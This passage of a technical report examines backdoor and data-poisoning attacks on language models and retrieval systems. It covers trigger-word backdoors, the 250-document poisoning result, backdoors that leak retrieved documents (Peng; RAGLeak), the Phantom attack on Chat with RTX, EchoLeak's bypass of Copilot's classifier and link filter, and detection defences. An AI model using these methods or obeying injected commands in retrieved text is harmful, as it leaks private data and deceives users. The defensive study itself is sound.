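The concealed attack worked best on a sentiment classifier, a program that labels text as positive or negative. The trigger was the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die", which was meant to make the classifier label even scathing remarks about the film as positive. The training set had 67,439 examples. To test the attack, the researchers put the film title into 100 negative sentences, in place of whatever each one was about.

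The classifier labelled 49% of these sentences as positive when the training data contained 50 concealed examples, and 100% when it contained 50 examples that named the film. Hiding the phrase therefore roughly halved the attack's effect. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%, so a standard accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor.

For "Apple iPhone", the researchers took a language model trained on Wikipedia and trained it further on about 50,000 Reddit comments. They then had it write 100 continuations of "Apple iPhone" and judged each by hand. With 150 concealed examples, nearly 20% of the continuations were negative. With only 100 samples, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

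This backdoor is much weaker than the one in the classifier, even though the attacker used three times as many examples. A text generator has to produce a whole negative sentence, while a classifier only has to switch labels. Even examples that named the iPhone had no effect when there were fewer than 50. The test also used the phrase as the opening of a text, so it didn't measure how an assistant would answer a customer's question about an iPhone.

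In a third test, the researchers tried to make a German-to-English translation program turn "iced coffee" into "hot coffee". The concealed examples succeeded more than 40% of the time, but only after the researchers allowed the word "coffee" in them. When the examples contained the full phrase, about thirty were enough to succeed 100% of the time.

### How many poisoned documents are enough?

The 150 concealed examples were about 0.3% of the Reddit comments. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the percentage of poisoned examples hardly matters. If an attacker always needed a fixed percentage, large models would be fairly safe, because their training data are so vast. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

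The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, which was meant to make the model produce harmless gibberish. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

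The researchers trained 72 models, planting 100, 250 or 500 documents in each one's training data. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. An earlier study had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training text, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

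The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably damaged text, and with 250 documents the increase ended above 200 for every model size. The backdoor was weakest in the smallest model, where perplexity rose by about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 520 in the three larger models, according to Anthropic's charts.

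Larger models learn more from each example, which might have cancelled out a dilution effect in this comparison. So Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The backdoor still appeared after about the same number of planted documents. Model size can't explain that result, so extra clean text must do little to dilute this kind of backdoor. The likely reason, as with a backdoored retriever, is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger.

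The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialized collection of examples. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger was present. If n is the total number of examples and m is the number of poisoned ones, the following formula fits the results:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^m))

To reach 80%, the attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. A hundredfold increase in the data requires about four more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit equally well, so this one shouldn't be used far outside the range they tested.

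The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how the victim trains the model. In a test with GPT-3.5-turbo, where the trigger made the model answer in German, lowering the learning rate raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The researchers found that the number grows very slowly, if at all, as the amount of clean data grows, not that 250 is a fixed threshold.

These backdoors were also fairly precise. One poisoned Llama model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, 7% of those that contained a similar-looking phrase, and none of those that contained neither. Few users would accidentally type something so close to a strange three-word phrase, so such false activations would seldom expose the attack.

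### Would 250 documents be enough for "iPhone"?

The triggers in the 2025 study were strings that hardly anyone writes, but "iPhone" already appears in many clean documents, from which the model learns how people normally write about iPhones. If one document in 10,000 mentions the phone, a collection of 10 million documents has about 1,000 clean mentions, and a collection of 200 million has about 20,000. The larger collection would therefore contain twenty times as much evidence to counter the same 250 planted documents.

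The near-constant number of poisoned examples may therefore not hold for natural triggers. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which as few as 100 poisoned examples gave arbitrary words and phrases a negative meaning, which suggests that common words can be triggers too. But that attack and the iPhone test by Wallace and colleagues both targeted fine-tuning, so neither shows how many poisoned examples a brand name would need as the initial training text grows into the billions of tokens.

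The behaviour was also unusually simple: the model produced gibberish, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to create backdoors that insert insecure code or get around safety training, and that it is unclear whether the pattern continues in models with more than 13 billion weights.

The study also did not establish that such a backdoor would last until customers use the model. Companies train a language model further to make it a helpful and safe assistant, and Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through a realistic version of this training. They also inserted the documents into the training data themselves. Anthropic thinks an attacker's main problem is getting any particular document into a company's training data, and that the number of documents matters less. Someone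 who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

### A word that makes the generator hand over its documents

In a system with retrieval, the generator's prompt includes other people's documents, and an attacker can also train the generator to reveal them. In *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this by poisoning the data used to fine-tune a medical assistant.

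Each poisoned example contained a medical question, some reference documents and a made-up trigger word, and its target response was a copy of the documents. The other examples had ordinary answers, so the model learned to copy only when the trigger was present. After a hospital installed such a model, the attacker would include the trigger word in a question and receive the documents the retriever had found. The attacker would not need to know anything about the retriever or the knowledge base, or to plant a document there.

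Here the attacker types the trigger personally, so a rare word that customers never use works best. The attack harms the people whose information is in the knowledge base, and they may never have used the system.

In the main test, the knowledge base held medical guidelines and 23.9 million research articles, and the retriever passed three documents to the generator. An attack counted as successful if the output included more than 95% of the named items in at least one of the three documents. With 5% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the average success rates on four collections of medical questions were as follows.

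| Generator | Average success rate | Lowest rate on any collection | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6% | 30.6% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.7% | 94.0% | 98.9% |
| Gemma-2B | 94.1% | 89.8% | 97.0% |

Llama's average is misleading because the attack worked at least 98.4% of the time on three collections but mostly failed on the fourth, PubMedQA.

An attacker could also just tell the assistant to repeat its documents, so the backdoor's effect should be compared with that of a plain command. Peng and colleagues tried three such commands on models fine-tuned without poison. With Gemma, the commands almost never worked, so nearly all of the leakage came from the backdoor. With Qwen, the best command worked between 52.6% and 65.4% of the time, which leaves less for the backdoor to add. With Llama on PubMedQA, the best command worked 44.2% of the time, more often than the backdoor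 did. Anyone who can talk to an assistant of this kind may therefore be able to extract its documents without a backdoor.

The backdoor did not visibly harm normal answers. On MedQA, one of the four collections, a clean Llama model answered 52.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Versions trained on 3% to 9% poisoned data scored between 51.2% and 56.6%, with no steady decline as the poisoned share rose.

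However, the backdoor also affected the model's behavior without the trigger. On another collection, each of the three plain commands worked at most 1% of the time on the original Gemma, but 16% to 20% of the time on the backdoored version. The model had apparently become more likely to copy from its prompt, even without the trigger. People who don't know about the trigger could therefore exploit the backdoor too, but an operator could also notice it by asking the model to repeat its documents and comparing the result with the original model's.

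Peng and colleagues also trained Gemma to paraphrase the documents instead of copying them. This succeeded in 63.6% of cases, but the standard was lower. The output only had to keep 61% of the named items, so a paraphrased medical record could lose more than a third of its names and terms and still count as a success.

Telling the model not to repeat anything from its documents lowered the success rate of verbatim copying only from 97.0% to 94.6%. A filter that blocked any output with more than 95% of a document's named items lowered the rate to zero, but this was inevitable because the definition of success used the same cutoff. An output with 94% of the items would have passed the filter and still been a serious leak. The same filter left paraphrased leaks at 43.0%.

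### RAGLeak and the model supply chain

Peng and colleagues assumed that an attacker could slip examples into someone else's training data. In *RAGLeak* (October 2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues (not the group behind *AgentPoison*) studied an attacker who supplies the finished generator, for example by publishing a model adapted to medical questions. Such an attacker controls all the training and doesn't need to keep the number of poisoned examples small. The researchers poisoned 40% of the fine-tuning data.

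The trigger was an emoji at the end of the question. When it was present, the model wrote out the retrieved documents in a disguised form that the attacker could convert back into readable text. In one test, the question was only about the dates of a golf tournament, but the retrieved email also contained a postal address and several phone numbers. The attacker could recover most of the email, including the contact details.

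An emoji suits this attack because adding it to a question barely affects the search, which still finds relevant documents. The three retrieved documents stayed the same for 80.5% to 86.4% of questions, depending on the collection, and usually only one changed for the rest.

Chen and colleagues tested models with about 3 billion weights from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. They counted an attack as successful if the recovered text scored above 0.5 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 1.

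| Documents in the knowledge base | Rate with a clean model | Rate with the backdoor and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations between patients and doctors | 0–1% | 91–100% |
| Company emails | 0% | 58–73% |
| Program code | 40–44% | 86–88% |

The clean models have a high rate on code because programs that do similar things tend to look similar, so a normal answer can score above 0.5 by resembling the code that the retriever found, without leaking it. After the same correction as in the "iPhone" results, the backdoor caused a leak in at least 77% to 79% of the cases where a clean model would have stayed below the threshold.

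The backdoors changed normal performance little. The researchers compared ordinary answers with reference answers on scales from 0 to 1, and in the main tests the backdoored models' scores differed from those of clean models by at most 0.03. The attack also succeeded on every medical question tested with Qwen3.5-4B, a model from 2026, so the weakness is not limited to older models. However, all the models in the study were small, with at most 8 billion weights.

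A filter that compares the output with the retrieved documents misses the leak because the output is disguised. But the scrambled text doesn't answer the user's question. When the researchers asked a second language model whether each response matched the user's request, it flagged 94% to 100% of the triggered outputs and added about one second per question. They don't report how often it flagged normal answers. An operator would need to know this before using the check, because even a small share of false alarms would block many legitimate answers.

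One question Souly and colleagues left open is whether more complex behaviour takes more poisoned examples to learn. Peng and colleagues used roughly 500 poisoned examples out of 10,000 to teach copying, while the RAGLeak attack used about 4,000 out of 10,000 to teach disguised copying. For disguised copying, most of the improvement came by the time the poisoned share reached 20% to 40%. These results only hint that more complex backdoors need more data, because the two studies used different models and triggers, and Peng and colleagues did not look for the smallest number of examples that works.

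### Whether clean fine-tuning removes the backdoor

Companies often download a model and fine-tune it on their own data. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning backdoored models on clean data mostly failed to remove the backdoor. The attack still succeeded on 89% to 100% of the medical questions, a drop of at most two percentage points. On emails and code, the rate stayed between 54% and 86%.

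This range is harder to interpret for code, because a clean model already reaches 40% to 44%. With Qwen, clean fine-tuning reduced the average overlap between the recovered code and the retrieved code from 0.87 to 0.60, compared with 0.46 for the clean model. By this measure, it removed about two thirds of the backdoor's effect. With Llama and Ministral, the overlap hardly changed.

Souly and colleagues found clean data much more effective against backdoors. When they fine-tuned Llama on all the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones, the attack success rate fell to almost zero. It took only 50 to 100 corrective examples to greatly weaken the backdoor that made GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German, though they did not remove it.

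Those corrective examples were German questions with English answers, so they trained the model directly against the unwanted behaviour. An operator who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't write examples like that. The fine-tuning in *RAGLeak* was closer to what a real company would do, since its clean data taught the model its normal task. Souly and colleagues also cite evidence that backdoors are more likely to persist in larger models, so training that removes a backdoor from a small model may not remove it from a large one.

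Fine-tuning is therefore not a reliable fix, and an operator who has reason to distrust a generator should replace it with one from a known source. In the meantime, access controls can limit the damage. A leaking generator can reveal only what the retriever gives it, so if the system searches only documents the user is allowed to read, a question containing the trigger won't expose any others. Chen and colleagues did not test their attack against such controls. The protection would fail if the attacker gained access to an employee's account, or if someone with broad access typed the trigger without knowing what it does.

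## What has been shown on deployed systems

Most of the attacks described so far ran on systems the researchers had built themselves and could inspect fully. A company that sells an assistant may keep some components secret and may process the search results further before passing them to the generator. Chaudhari and colleagues tried their attack on one finished product, NVIDIA's Chat with RTX, which answers questions from files on the user's own computer.

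### One file in Chat with RTX

Chaudhari and colleagues installed the program with NVIDIA's default settings. The generator, a compressed version of the small open model Mistral 7B, received the top four retrieved passages. NVIDIA does not disclose which retriever the program uses, so the researchers computed their planted text using Contriever and hoped it would work on the program's retriever too. They did not tailor any text to the generator and relied on a command in plain English.

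In the first test, the trigger was "Xbox" and the knowledge base was the small collection of gaming articles that comes with the program. The researchers added one file containing only the planted passage. When a question included "Xbox", the passage ranked first, and Mistral's response began with a statement of hatred for Xbox and then addressed the question.

The second test used about 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, with "credit" as the trigger. Many of the emails contain that word, so the planted passage had to compete with them for retrieval. It still ranked in the top four, and Mistral copied out all the retrieved text, including other people's emails. A question about finance tips that didn't contain "credit" did not retrieve the planted passage.

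The tests show that the attack can work on a product whose retriever the attacker doesn't know, but not how often it works. Chaudhari and colleagues present screenshots of individual answers and give no success rate. Even three successes in three questions with the trigger would be weak evidence of a high rate, because an attack that works only 37% of the time would produce that result about one time in twenty. A single finance question is even weaker evidence about how often the backdoor activates without the trigger.

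The researchers told NVIDIA about the attack. They had put the files on their own machine, so they did not test how an attacker would get a file onto someone else's.

### Why the planted text worked on an unknown retriever

This success is surprising because text fitted to Contriever had mostly failed on other retrievers in laboratory tests. The text did transfer fully to another document collection, which is less surprising because L doesn't depend on the other documents.

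Chaudhari and colleagues don't explain why Chat with RTX was easier to attack than the other retrievers they tested in the laboratory. NVIDIA's retriever might resemble Contriever, or the researchers might have been lucky with the few questions they show, but both explanations are inferences.

The small size of the knowledge base probably helped the attack too. If the scores of all the passages for one question followed a bell curve, a planted passage would have to score about 4.9 standard deviations above the average to reach the top five among 8.8 million passages. It would need about 3.8 to reach the top four among 50,000, and about 2.4 among 500. Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, because a few relevant passages score far above the rest. But a planted passage that loses part of its advantage on a retriever it wasn't designed for can still be retrieved from a small collection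 when it would fail in a large one.

The computed text may not have been necessary in the gaming collection. The command contained the word "Xbox", and simple word matching works better when there are few competing documents. Chaudhari and colleagues don't report trying a handwritten file on Chat with RTX. If one had worked as well, the "Xbox" test would be evidence that small collections are easy to attack rather than that computed text transfers between retrievers. This explanation fits the Enron test less well, because the command there didn't contain "credit".

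### Moving the attack to another generator

Chaudhari and colleagues also tested refusals on two commercial OpenAI models, in the versions available in 2024. They kept Contriever as the retriever and used a plain command.

| Trigger | Refusals, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Refusals, GPT-4 | Planted document missed the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Netflix" | 68.0% | 24.0% | 2.7% |
| "Spotify" | 53.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
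| "iPhone" | 50.7% | 10.7% | 9.3% |

These tests didn't measure how often the models refuse such questions without an attack, and the four small open models had refused between 6.7% and 57.3% of them without one. GPT-4 refused in about eight of 75 trials with "iPhone" (10.7%), and the attack may have caused anywhere from none to all of those refusals.

GPT-4 probably refused less often than the open models because it was better at ignoring a command in a retrieved passage. The researchers attribute the lower rates partly to GPT-4's stronger safety training and partly to not having the models' weights, which they needed to compute a string that would make the models obey. But the open models had followed the refusal command without such a string, so the missing weights can't explain the difference. GPT-4's resistance also depended on the wording, since Xue and colleagues got it to refuse more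 than 70% of triggered questions with a different kind of text.

Adding a computed string can even weaken the attack if the attacker fitted it to a different generator from the one the system uses. The next table compares the hostile answers produced by the command alone with those produced by the command plus a string fitted to another model.

| Generator under attack | String fitted to | "Amazon" | "LeBron James" | "Xbox" |
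|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Vicuna-7B | 80.0% → 69.3% | 90.7% → 76.0% | 88.0% → 34.6% |
| Gemma-2B | Gemma-7B | 80.0% → 49.3% | 90.7% → 81.3% | 88.0% → 73.3% |
| Gemma-7B | Vicuna-7B | 41.3% → 28.0% | 50.7% → 62.7% | 40.0% → 29.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | Gemma-7B | 57.3% → 29.3% | 17.3% → 22.7% | 68.0% → 46.7% |

The string lowered the rate in ten of the twelve cases. Llama3-8B, which isn't in the table, gave almost the same results with and without it. Keeping the generator secret therefore removes the benefit of the computed string, but it doesn't protect a model that already follows plain commands.

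The closest evidence for newer generators comes from attacks on questions known in advance. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max alongside three older or smaller models in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*. With a simple retriever, three published attacks produced the attacker's answer for 84% to 96% of the chosen questions, and the newer models were no more resistant than the others. But these attacks plant false facts, and a model that has learned to ignore commands in its documents may still repeat a false statement from one. The results therefore don't show how often a current model would follow a command in a document retrieved by the word "iPhone".

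### How splitting and reranking get in the way

Many commercial systems do more than pick the passages with the highest dot products. Nie and colleagues tested two common additions, and the success rates of the three published attacks fell to between 12% and 37%. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, for example, the success rate of the attack by Zou and colleagues fell from 88.2% to 13.3%.

One addition was chunking, which splits documents into passages and can cut a planted text in two. If a system cuts a web page every 256 tokens, a 150-token planted text that starts at a random point in the page has a 42% chance of staying whole, because it must begin at one of the first 107 positions of a passage. A short file with nothing else in it, like those in Chat with RTX, stays whole because it starts at the beginning of a passage.

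Nie and colleagues measured the damage from chunking by dividing the score of a document's best piece by the score of the whole document. For example, a document that scores 0.80 whole and 0.26 in its best piece keeps about a third of its score. With pieces of 128 characters, or about 20 words, the median ratio for the three published attacks was between 0.30 and 0.34. Even their largest pieces, at 512 characters, were shorter than the 100-word passages that Lewis and colleagues used, so chunking probably does less damage in a typical system.

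The other addition was a reranker, a second model that reorders the best results from the first search. A retriever computes separate embeddings for the query and the passage, but this kind of reranker reads the two together and scores the pair. This is too slow for millions of passages, so the system does it only for a short list. A passage whose embedding is close to the query's can still drop in the ranking because it doesn't answer the question.

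The main results come from adding chunking and reranking at the same time, so they can't show how much each contributed. The success rates also include some answers that were partly correct. In the test with GPT-4o and a simple retriever, 88.2% of answers counted as successes for the attack by Zou and colleagues, and 32.6% contained the correct answer. These add up to 120.8%, so at least a fifth of the answers must have counted as successes even though they contained the correct answer.

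Nie and colleagues then designed planted documents whose pieces each read like a complete answer to the chosen question. These succeeded 89% to 96% of the time despite chunking and reranking. With GPT-4o, success fell from 92.2% to 43.4% when they left out the requirement that the text be coherent, and to 55.8% when they left out the reranker instead. These results don't support the researchers' view that the documents succeeded mainly because the text was fitted to a reranker.

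None of these tests used a trigger word. Reranking may be a bigger obstacle for a trigger-word attack, because one passage has to rank highly for questions about batteries, prices and repairs, and it can't answer them all well. This is an inference, and it applies better to computed text than to the one-sided articles that Xue and colleagues planted, which might look relevant to many questions about their topic.

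### Adding a keyword search

Another common design, hybrid search, combines the retriever's results with those of a keyword search, which scores passages by the words they share with the question. Sung and colleagues merged the two ranked lists with the formula

combined score = 1 / (60 + keyword rank) + 1 / (60 + embedding rank)

If a planted passage ranks first by embedding but doesn't appear in the keyword list, its combined score is 1/61, or about 0.016. An ordinary passage that ranks 20th in both lists scores 2/80, or 0.025. Any passage in the top 61 of both lists beats the planted one, so a text that exploits only the embedding retriever can easily drop out of the results.

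Hybrid search does little to stop an attacker who knows the question. Sung and colleagues planted documents that repeated the question and added an instruction. One such document was enough to reach the top ten results for every question in the scientific collection and for 88.9% of questions in a medical one. The documents ranked well in both of the searches that hybrid search combines because they contained all the words in the question.

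An attacker who relies on a trigger knows only one word of the user's question in advance. If that word is "iPhone" and the knowledge base is large, thousands of passages match it equally well, and those that also match the rest of the question rank higher. But if the trigger is the name of a product that appears in only three documents, any planted document that mentions it is likely to rank near the top of the keyword list. Hybrid search should therefore protect common names better than rare ones, though Sung and colleagues did not test triggers.

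### SilentRetrieval and documents that read normally

The defences above work partly because computed text looks odd or doesn't answer the question. Qian (2026) designed the attack in *SilentRetrieval* to avoid both problems. It starts from the passage that ranks highest for a known question, changes some of its words while keeping it readable, and adds a sentence with a false answer. Qian calls this sentence a "trigger", but it is part of the document rather than a word in the user's question, so the attack is query-specific poisoning.

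The main test used 361,000 Wikipedia passages and one planted document per question. Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, generated the answers, and GPT-4 judged whether they endorsed the false claim. The last column divides the second percentage by the first.

| Search method | Planted document in the top five | False claim endorsed | Success once in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 76.8% | 57.5% | 75% |
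| With keyword search | 68.1% | 52.3% | 77% |
| With a reranker | 62.4% | 46.8% | 75% |
| With both | 54.7% | 41.5% | 76% |

Hybrid search and reranking kept out some of the planted documents but did not protect the generator from those that got through, so the last column hardly changes. They also kept out far fewer documents than in the tests by Nie and colleagues, probably because Qian's documents began as good answers to the question. Larger rerankers did somewhat better, and an attacker who prepared for a particular reranker regained about half of the success lost to it.

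Qian's documents also transferred between retrievers much better than the trigger-word passages did. Qian fitted them to Contriever, but they also ranked in the top ten for 72.8% of questions on the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues. The passage by Chaudhari and colleagues had never reached the top five on that retriever. Qian's documents reached the top ten for 64.7% of questions on a commercial embedding model from OpenAI and 57.2% on one from Cohere.

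A likely reason is that any good retriever ranks a passage on the right subject highly, whereas the shift caused by the word "iPhone" differs from one retriever to the next. The subject can't be the whole reason, because when Qian added the false sentence without first changing other words, the document reached the top ten only 38.2% of the time, even on Contriever. Qian's main test also used a much smaller collection than MS MARCO, but size mattered less than it might for a trigger-word passage. With 21 million passages, Qian's documents still reached the top ten for 74.2% of questions, compared with 84.6% in the main test.

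### EchoLeak and attacks outside the laboratory

In 2025, the security group Aim Labs disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents, leak private data. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack got past a Microsoft classifier meant to catch injected instructions and a safeguard that removed links. The attacker needed no account at the company, and the victim didn't have to click on anything.

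EchoLeak is indirect prompt injection, and the published accounts of it don't describe a trigger word. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack did not depend on any specific behaviour by the user. The email only had to match something the user might ask about. Aim Labs made a match more likely by covering many likely subjects, either in several emails or in one long email that the system would split into passages. Chunking helped the attack because each passage could be retrieved for a different question.

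An attacker who wants to obtain data benefits from matching as many questions as possible, and a trigger would restrict the attack to questions containing one word. A trigger makes more sense for someone who wants to damage one brand and go unnoticed the rest of the time.

EchoLeak does show two things that the Chat with RTX tests did not. The malicious text arrived from outside in an ordinary email, and the private data could leave the system, unlike the Enron emails copied in those tests. The software developer Willison (2025) explains that such attacks often put the stolen data in a link to the attacker's server, and that similar attacks had already been found in "a dozen different products". His description doesn't involve trigger words either.

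Aim Labs demonstrated the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, before the public disclosure in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild.

Neither EchoLeak nor the Chat with RTX test involved criminals using a trigger word. If no such case has come to light, that is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. EchoLeak would have sent data to an outside server, which an investigator might trace, but a trigger-word attack on a brand might leave only a few bad answers about iPhones, which a customer could easily mistake for the assistant's ordinary errors.

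## Finding planted documents before the language model reads them

A planted document has no effect until it enters the knowledge base, so the obvious defence is to limit who can add text. If only a few employees can add manuals to a shop's assistant, an outsider has to steal an account or persuade one of them to upload the file. These limits don't stop a dishonest employee, and they are impossible when the system exists to search text from outsiders. For example, the email in the EchoLeak attack reached Copilot because anyone can write to a company.

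### Records of origin and integrity checks

The operator can also store each passage's source, author and date of arrival. Each passage needs its own record because the system splits documents up. These records let the operator search only trusted sources for some questions, though they don't keep planted documents out. If a planted document turns up, the operator can use the records to find and delete everything else from the same source.

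An integrity check compares a document with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text and saved when the document was approved. Changing even one character changes the fingerprint, so the check reveals later tampering, but it won't catch a document that was already harmful when it was approved. The operator should also recompute some of the embeddings in the index, because an attacker with access to the index could change an embedding without changing the text.

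These controls are much weaker when the system collects text from the open web. A record of origin shows which website a document came from, but a malicious edit to Wikipedia has the same origin as every legitimate article there. Fingerprints help little because legitimate pages also change often. The operator could accept only sites with reliable editors, but would lose much of the web's useful content. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to recognize planted documents by their text or embeddings.

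### Flagging text that a language model finds improbable

The computed text in many planted documents looks like gibberish, so an operator can measure how predictable each document is and flag the least predictable ones. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(token i, given the tokens before it) )

Here n is the number of tokens and P is the probability a language model gives each one. If every token has a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100.

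In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small, old model. On Natural Questions, ordinary documents scored 143. Documents with tokens computed to fool the retriever Contriever scored 989, and those aimed at another retriever, ANCE, scored 5,726. But documents with the whole question copied into them scored 119, and documents rewritten by a language model to match the question scored 74. A filter that flags high perplexity would therefore rate both kinds as safer than ordinary text. Munir and colleagues also note that text written by a language model is often more fluent than genuine web text.

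Even computed text doesn't always stand out. On FiQA, a collection of 57,638 documents about finance, the documents aimed at Contriever scored only 274. Pathmanathan and colleagues report one score for each kind of document but not the spread, so it isn't clear how many ordinary documents a filter would flag at a given threshold.

A planted passage can also avoid detection by including enough plain English to lower its average perplexity. Suppose 50 tokens of computed gibberish have a perplexity of 5,000 and the other 100 tokens are plain English with a perplexity of 30. The whole passage has a perplexity of about 165, close to the 143 of ordinary documents. Scoring short stretches separately would expose the gibberish, but it would also flag more part numbers, tables and foreign names.

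A perplexity filter has a reasonable chance of catching the passages that Chaudhari and colleagues planted for "iPhone", because those passages contained computed text. It is much less likely to catch readable documents like Qian's.

### CleanBase looks for groups of similar documents

An attacker who plants several documents for the same purpose usually makes them similar. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this similarity to search the whole knowledge base for planted documents before anyone asks a question.

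They start by linking each document to the ten others whose embeddings are most similar to its own. This links almost everything to something, so they then keep only the unusually strong links. They take a random half of the links, calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the similarities, and set a threshold at

τ = μ + 2.5σ

They delete every link that does not exceed τ, then look for cliques, which are groups of at least three documents that are all linked to one another. They remove every document in a clique from the knowledge base.

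Suppose μ is 0.70 and σ is 0.08, so τ is 0.90. Three planted documents with pairwise similarities of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.92 form a clique, and the method removes them. If the last similarity were 0.88, that pair would not be linked and the method would keep all three documents.

The researchers tested nine attacks, including their own reproduction of Phantom, the trigger-word attack by Chaudhari and colleagues. The table compares CleanBase's results on Phantom with those of two detectors that examine each document separately. The rates are averages over six collections, and the times are for FiQA.

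| Detector | Planted documents missed | Ordinary documents flagged | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanBase | 16.5% | 1.6% | 1 minute |
| PromptGuard | 29.4% | 27.9% | 13 minutes |
| DataSentinel | 99.2% | 0.4% | 614 minutes |

CleanBase reduced the average success rate of the Phantom attack from 40.2% to 11.5%. Some of the remaining successes may not come from planted documents. Against the simplest attack in the study, CleanBase found every planted document, but 6.3% of answers still counted as successes for the attacker.

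This result suggests a defence against trigger words, but it may not hold for the original attack, in which Chaudhari and colleagues planted only one document for each target. Jin and colleagues must have planted several, because planted documents filled 93.7% of the top-five places on average before the defence, and a single document can fill at most 20%.

CleanBase can't catch a lone planted document unless it happens to form a clique with two ordinary ones. Jin and colleagues state that one or two planted documents escape detection by definition, and in their test on FiQA, CleanBase gave no protection against so few. They argue that being limited to so few still weakens the attacker, because cutting the number from five to two reduced the success of one query-specific attack from 42% to 29%. That argument doesn't apply to the "iPhone" attack, which needed only one document.

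CleanBase is still useful against attackers who need many documents, such as those who target a whole topic. How well it works depends on the embedding model. On Natural Questions, it missed 9.6% of the documents from a query-specific attack with one model and 92.6% with another. When an attacker who knew the method made the documents less alike, it missed 96% of them on average.

Even a false alarm rate below 2% can mean a lot of documents. On HotpotQA, CleanBase flagged 4.0% of 5.2 million documents, or about 209,000. Deleting the flagged documents had little effect on ordinary answers in the study. The answers' average similarity to reference answers was 74.7 out of 100 before deletion and 75.1 after.

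Jin and colleagues explain that these collections contain the same information many times over. To test the damage more directly, they wrote questions about documents that at least one of the three detectors had wrongly flagged. After CleanBase deleted the documents it had flagged, the retriever found the source document for 85.0% of these questions, down from 93.8%. This drop probably understates the harm. PromptGuard flagged far more documents than the other detectors, so CleanBase would have left most of the documents in this test in place. When PromptGuard deleted the documents it had flagged, the rate fell to 10.3%.

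A company's files may also contain many near-copies, such as yearly editions of a manual or contracts based on one template. These could easily form cliques, so an operator should have someone review the flagged documents before deleting them.

### RAGPart splits a document and RAGMask covers parts of it

A lone planted document has no similar documents alongside it, but it may still be detectable. The parts of a good passage tend to be about the same thing, whereas a planted passage may match the question only because of a few tokens. Pathmanathan and colleagues designed two methods that use this difference.

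RAGPart divides each document into fragments and computes an embedding for each fragment. With five fragments, there are ten ways to choose three of them. For each choice, the method averages the three embeddings and uses the average to represent the document in a search. The documents that appear most often across the ten searches make up the final results.

Suppose a planted document scores 1.2 as a whole on a question and outranks an ordinary document that scores 0.9. Of the planted document's five fragments, the one containing the computed text scores 1.5 and the other four score 0.2 each. An average of three fragments scores (1.5 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.63 if it includes the computed text and 0.20 if it doesn't. If every fragment of the ordinary document scores 0.9, the ordinary document ranks higher in all ten searches.

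The protection depends on how much of the document the computed text fills. In their mathematical analysis, Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that an average favours the attacker only if it includes at least two poisoned fragments. If two of the five fragments are poisoned, only three of the ten averages include both, so a majority vote still works. If three are poisoned, seven of the ten averages include at least two of them, and the vote can fail.

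RAGMask works on a short list of search results. It masks a few neighbouring tokens at a time and measures how far the document's score falls. If the score falls by at least a threshold δ, the method deletes those tokens. With δ at 0.05, it deletes tokens if masking them lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.55, but keeps them if the score falls only to 0.79. After deleting tokens, RAGMask scores the shortened documents again and keeps the best.

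Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both methods only on query-specific poisoning. For each question, they altered three unrelated documents so that the retriever would find them. Without a defence, at least one altered document reached the results for 10% to 95% of questions, depending on the attack, the retriever and the collection. RAGPart with groups of three fragments lowered this range to between 0% and 14%, and RAGMask lowered it to between 0% and 9%.

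False alarms show up as good documents missing from the results, because the methods don't label documents as safe or malicious. The next table shows how often at least one relevant document was retrieved on Natural Questions without an attack. Multilingual E5 and GTE Large are retrievers.

| Retriever | No defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% |
| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% |
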